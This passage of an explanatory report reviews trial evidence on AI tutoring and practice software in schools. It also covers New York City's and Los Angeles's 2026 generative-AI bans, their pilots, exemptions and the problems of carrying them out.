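The daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes would have come to between 125 and 200 minutes a week, but schools shortened, repurposed or canceled them for assemblies, tests, field trips and staff absences. A district that sets aside an hour a week for software should probably expect much less than an hour of practice. The trial can't measure the effect of the protected time, because the comparison grades had the same sessions.

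The evidence for coaching teachers is better. In two earlier field experiments, Oreopoulos and other colleagues (2024) gave teachers weekly coaching on how to use Khan Academy in their math classes. Students of the coached teachers gained 0.12 to 0.22 SD more than other students, a much larger intent-to-treat effect than that of the Khanmigo program. The gains came mostly from classrooms where students practiced at least 35 minutes a week on average. Teachers in those classrooms had believed in the program from the start, set a fixed time for practice, and followed up with struggling students.

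That last finding supports both sides. Teachers who believed in the program got better results, as people who blame resistance would expect. But teachers weren't assigned to believe in it, and those who start out enthusiastic may be better organized. Oreopoulos and Low also cite Ferman and colleagues (2019), who found that gains from Khan Academy were concentrated in schools that set aside sessions for it and had teachers who built it into their lessons. Programs in which students alternate between a human tutor and software look promising too, because they may keep most of the benefit of tutoring at a lower cost.

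The evidence that teachers should choose the tool themselves is weaker. The university instructors who designed their own AI tools raised exam scores, but they had all volunteered. None of these trials tested the question directly by letting some teachers choose their software and assigning the same software to others.

### New York City's moratorium

In 2026 the two largest American school districts went in the opposite direction. On September 2, eight days before classes began, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from its program for two-year-olds through grade 8. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). No student of any age may use a companion chatbot.

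High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what its risks are. Up to 50,000 of them may also pilot one of five tools, with a trained teacher and in no more than five classes per school. The limits below come from New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

| Tool | What students do with it | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
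| Edia | Practice math with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher chose | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for one assignment and check their output for bias | 45 minutes a week, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Build an AI project about a community problem | One class period a week |

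Even these limits are unclear. The city expects Brisk sessions of 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week, which adds up to at most 30 minutes, not 40. The mayor's announcement allows sessions of up to 20 minutes.

Students with disabilities and students learning English can keep the tools they need, and students in career programs such as computer science can use AI under supervision. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, but they may not use it to grade, monitor behavior, or decide which students move up a grade. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts the student ban with teachers' access. The trials of AI for teachers had results about as mixed as the trials of AI for students.

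The city is developing what it calls a limited evaluation of the pilots but will have trouble measuring their effect on learning. Twenty minutes a week with Edia comes to about 12 hours over a 36-week year. If an hour with Edia taught as much as an hour on Khan Academy, the gain would be between 0.06 and 0.10 SD. Even with 53 groups of students over two years, the Tennessee trial only barely detected a gain of that size. High schools also apply for the pilots, so the ones that get them may differ from the rest.

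The moratorium will be even harder to evaluate because it began in every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no comparison group. In April 2027, before that spring's state test results are available, a coalition of educators, parents, students and union representatives will recommend what to do next.

### Who wanted the New York policy

In March, the city had instead proposed a traffic-light system that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Parents objected, and protesters delivered a petition for a two-year moratorium with more than 2,200 signatures (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause (ArcaMax). The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and in July told principals to stop buying software until there was a new policy.

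Unlike the iPads, this was a central decision that at least some teachers had demanded. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a coalition that pressed for the change and included a group within the teachers' union, and two of its members wanted the city to restrict AI further.

Opponents said the city was depriving students of skills they would need after graduation. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, said technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English (Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*). The city exempted many of the tools Jackson had in mind, though teachers may not know which ones. Some supporters also objected. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that opposes AI in schools, called the high school pilots a "gift" to the technology industry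 (Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*).

### Los Angeles blocks AI for everyone

Los Angeles went further on the same day, blocking generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students for the 2026–27 school year. Until then, students aged 13 and older could use approved tools after lessons on digital citizenship, the district told K-12 Dive.

District staff announced the block at the first meeting of a committee the school board set up to write an AI policy. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement surprised the board members present, although the committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the block. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens had come to ask for a moratorium and gave speeches of thanks instead. The same group had campaigned for the district's limits on screen time, which the board passed unanimously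 in June. Those limits ban screens in kindergarten and first grade and cap middle and high school students at two hours a day (K-12 Dive (2026)).

The block works through a web filter, so it covers school laptops and tablets, and any personal device where a student is signed in to a district account. It doesn't cover other phones or home computers. The committee will recommend a lasting policy by the end of the school year.

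### The first months of the bans

The early evidence is about how well the districts carried out the bans, and there is none yet on how the bans affected learning. New York's mayor said the city would disable AI features in 38 programs but didn't name them. Chalkbeat obtained the list after asking for more than a month (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). It included widely used reading and math curriculums and a chatbot that the city's Education Department had developed. Several companies said their products didn't contain the kind of AI the policy forbids, and a few others had turned the features off and received permission to continue.

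The ban also conflicted with an earlier mandate. New York requires its elementary schools to use one of three reading programs, and the digital version of the most popular one, from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, was among the products whose AI features had to be disabled, according to Route Fifty's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Teachers therefore had to use the program without those features, and the companies had about a week to work out which parts to disable.

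Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, doubts that a district can switch generative AI off, because companies have built it into search engines, presentation software and predictive text. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but these appear at the top of the page, where students can't easily avoid reading them. Clancy called it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere, and argued that bans push companies to remove the worst features (Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). The fact that companies switched off their AI for New York gives that argument some support.

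### How a ban differs from a mandate

With both the iPad program and the AI bans, a few people at the top of a very large district made the decision shortly before teachers had to act on it. On enforcement, New York's mayor said the city trusted its teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, wanted the city to check the software at the source instead of leaving schools to work out afterward what was allowed. Los Angeles teachers made a similar complaint about the iPads. In both cases, the district announced a policy before finishing the work that would make it possible to follow.

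But a ban needs less from teachers. A school can block a chatbot on all its laptops overnight with a filter, while it needs teachers to build good lessons around an iPad. A ban depends on teachers most for homework, which the filter doesn't cover. New York treats AI use on assignments as plagiarism, yet teachers say it is hard to prove, and some say the city has been unclear about the punishment.

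The strongest evidence of harm concerns general-purpose chatbots that students use at home, but bans on school devices mostly remove tutors and practice programs, which few students were using much anyway. The bans therefore probably cause little loss of learning and offer little protection. The protection should be smallest in the elementary grades, since the ALEKS records showed almost no sign of outsourcing among fifth graders. A ban might still help if it persuades parents to set similar rules at home, as Samuels hopes.

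Sam Illingworth, who writes about AI and opposes the bans, fears that they do the most harm to students whose only supervised use of AI was at school. In *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, Illingworth (2026) cites a national study of schools that locked students' phones in pouches. Phone use fell a lot, but the average effect on test scores was close to zero. A phone mainly distracts students, while a chatbot can do their work. Still, the study shows that a ban can reduce use without raising scores. A mandate can likewise increase use without raising scores.

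Bans can be as short-lived as mandates. Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York's did so in January 2023. By May, New York's then chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Organized parents make a quick reversal less likely this time. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

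The greater pressure may come from vendors. In November 2026, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). If Google keeps this policy, the district will have to give up either its most familiar research tool or part of its ban.
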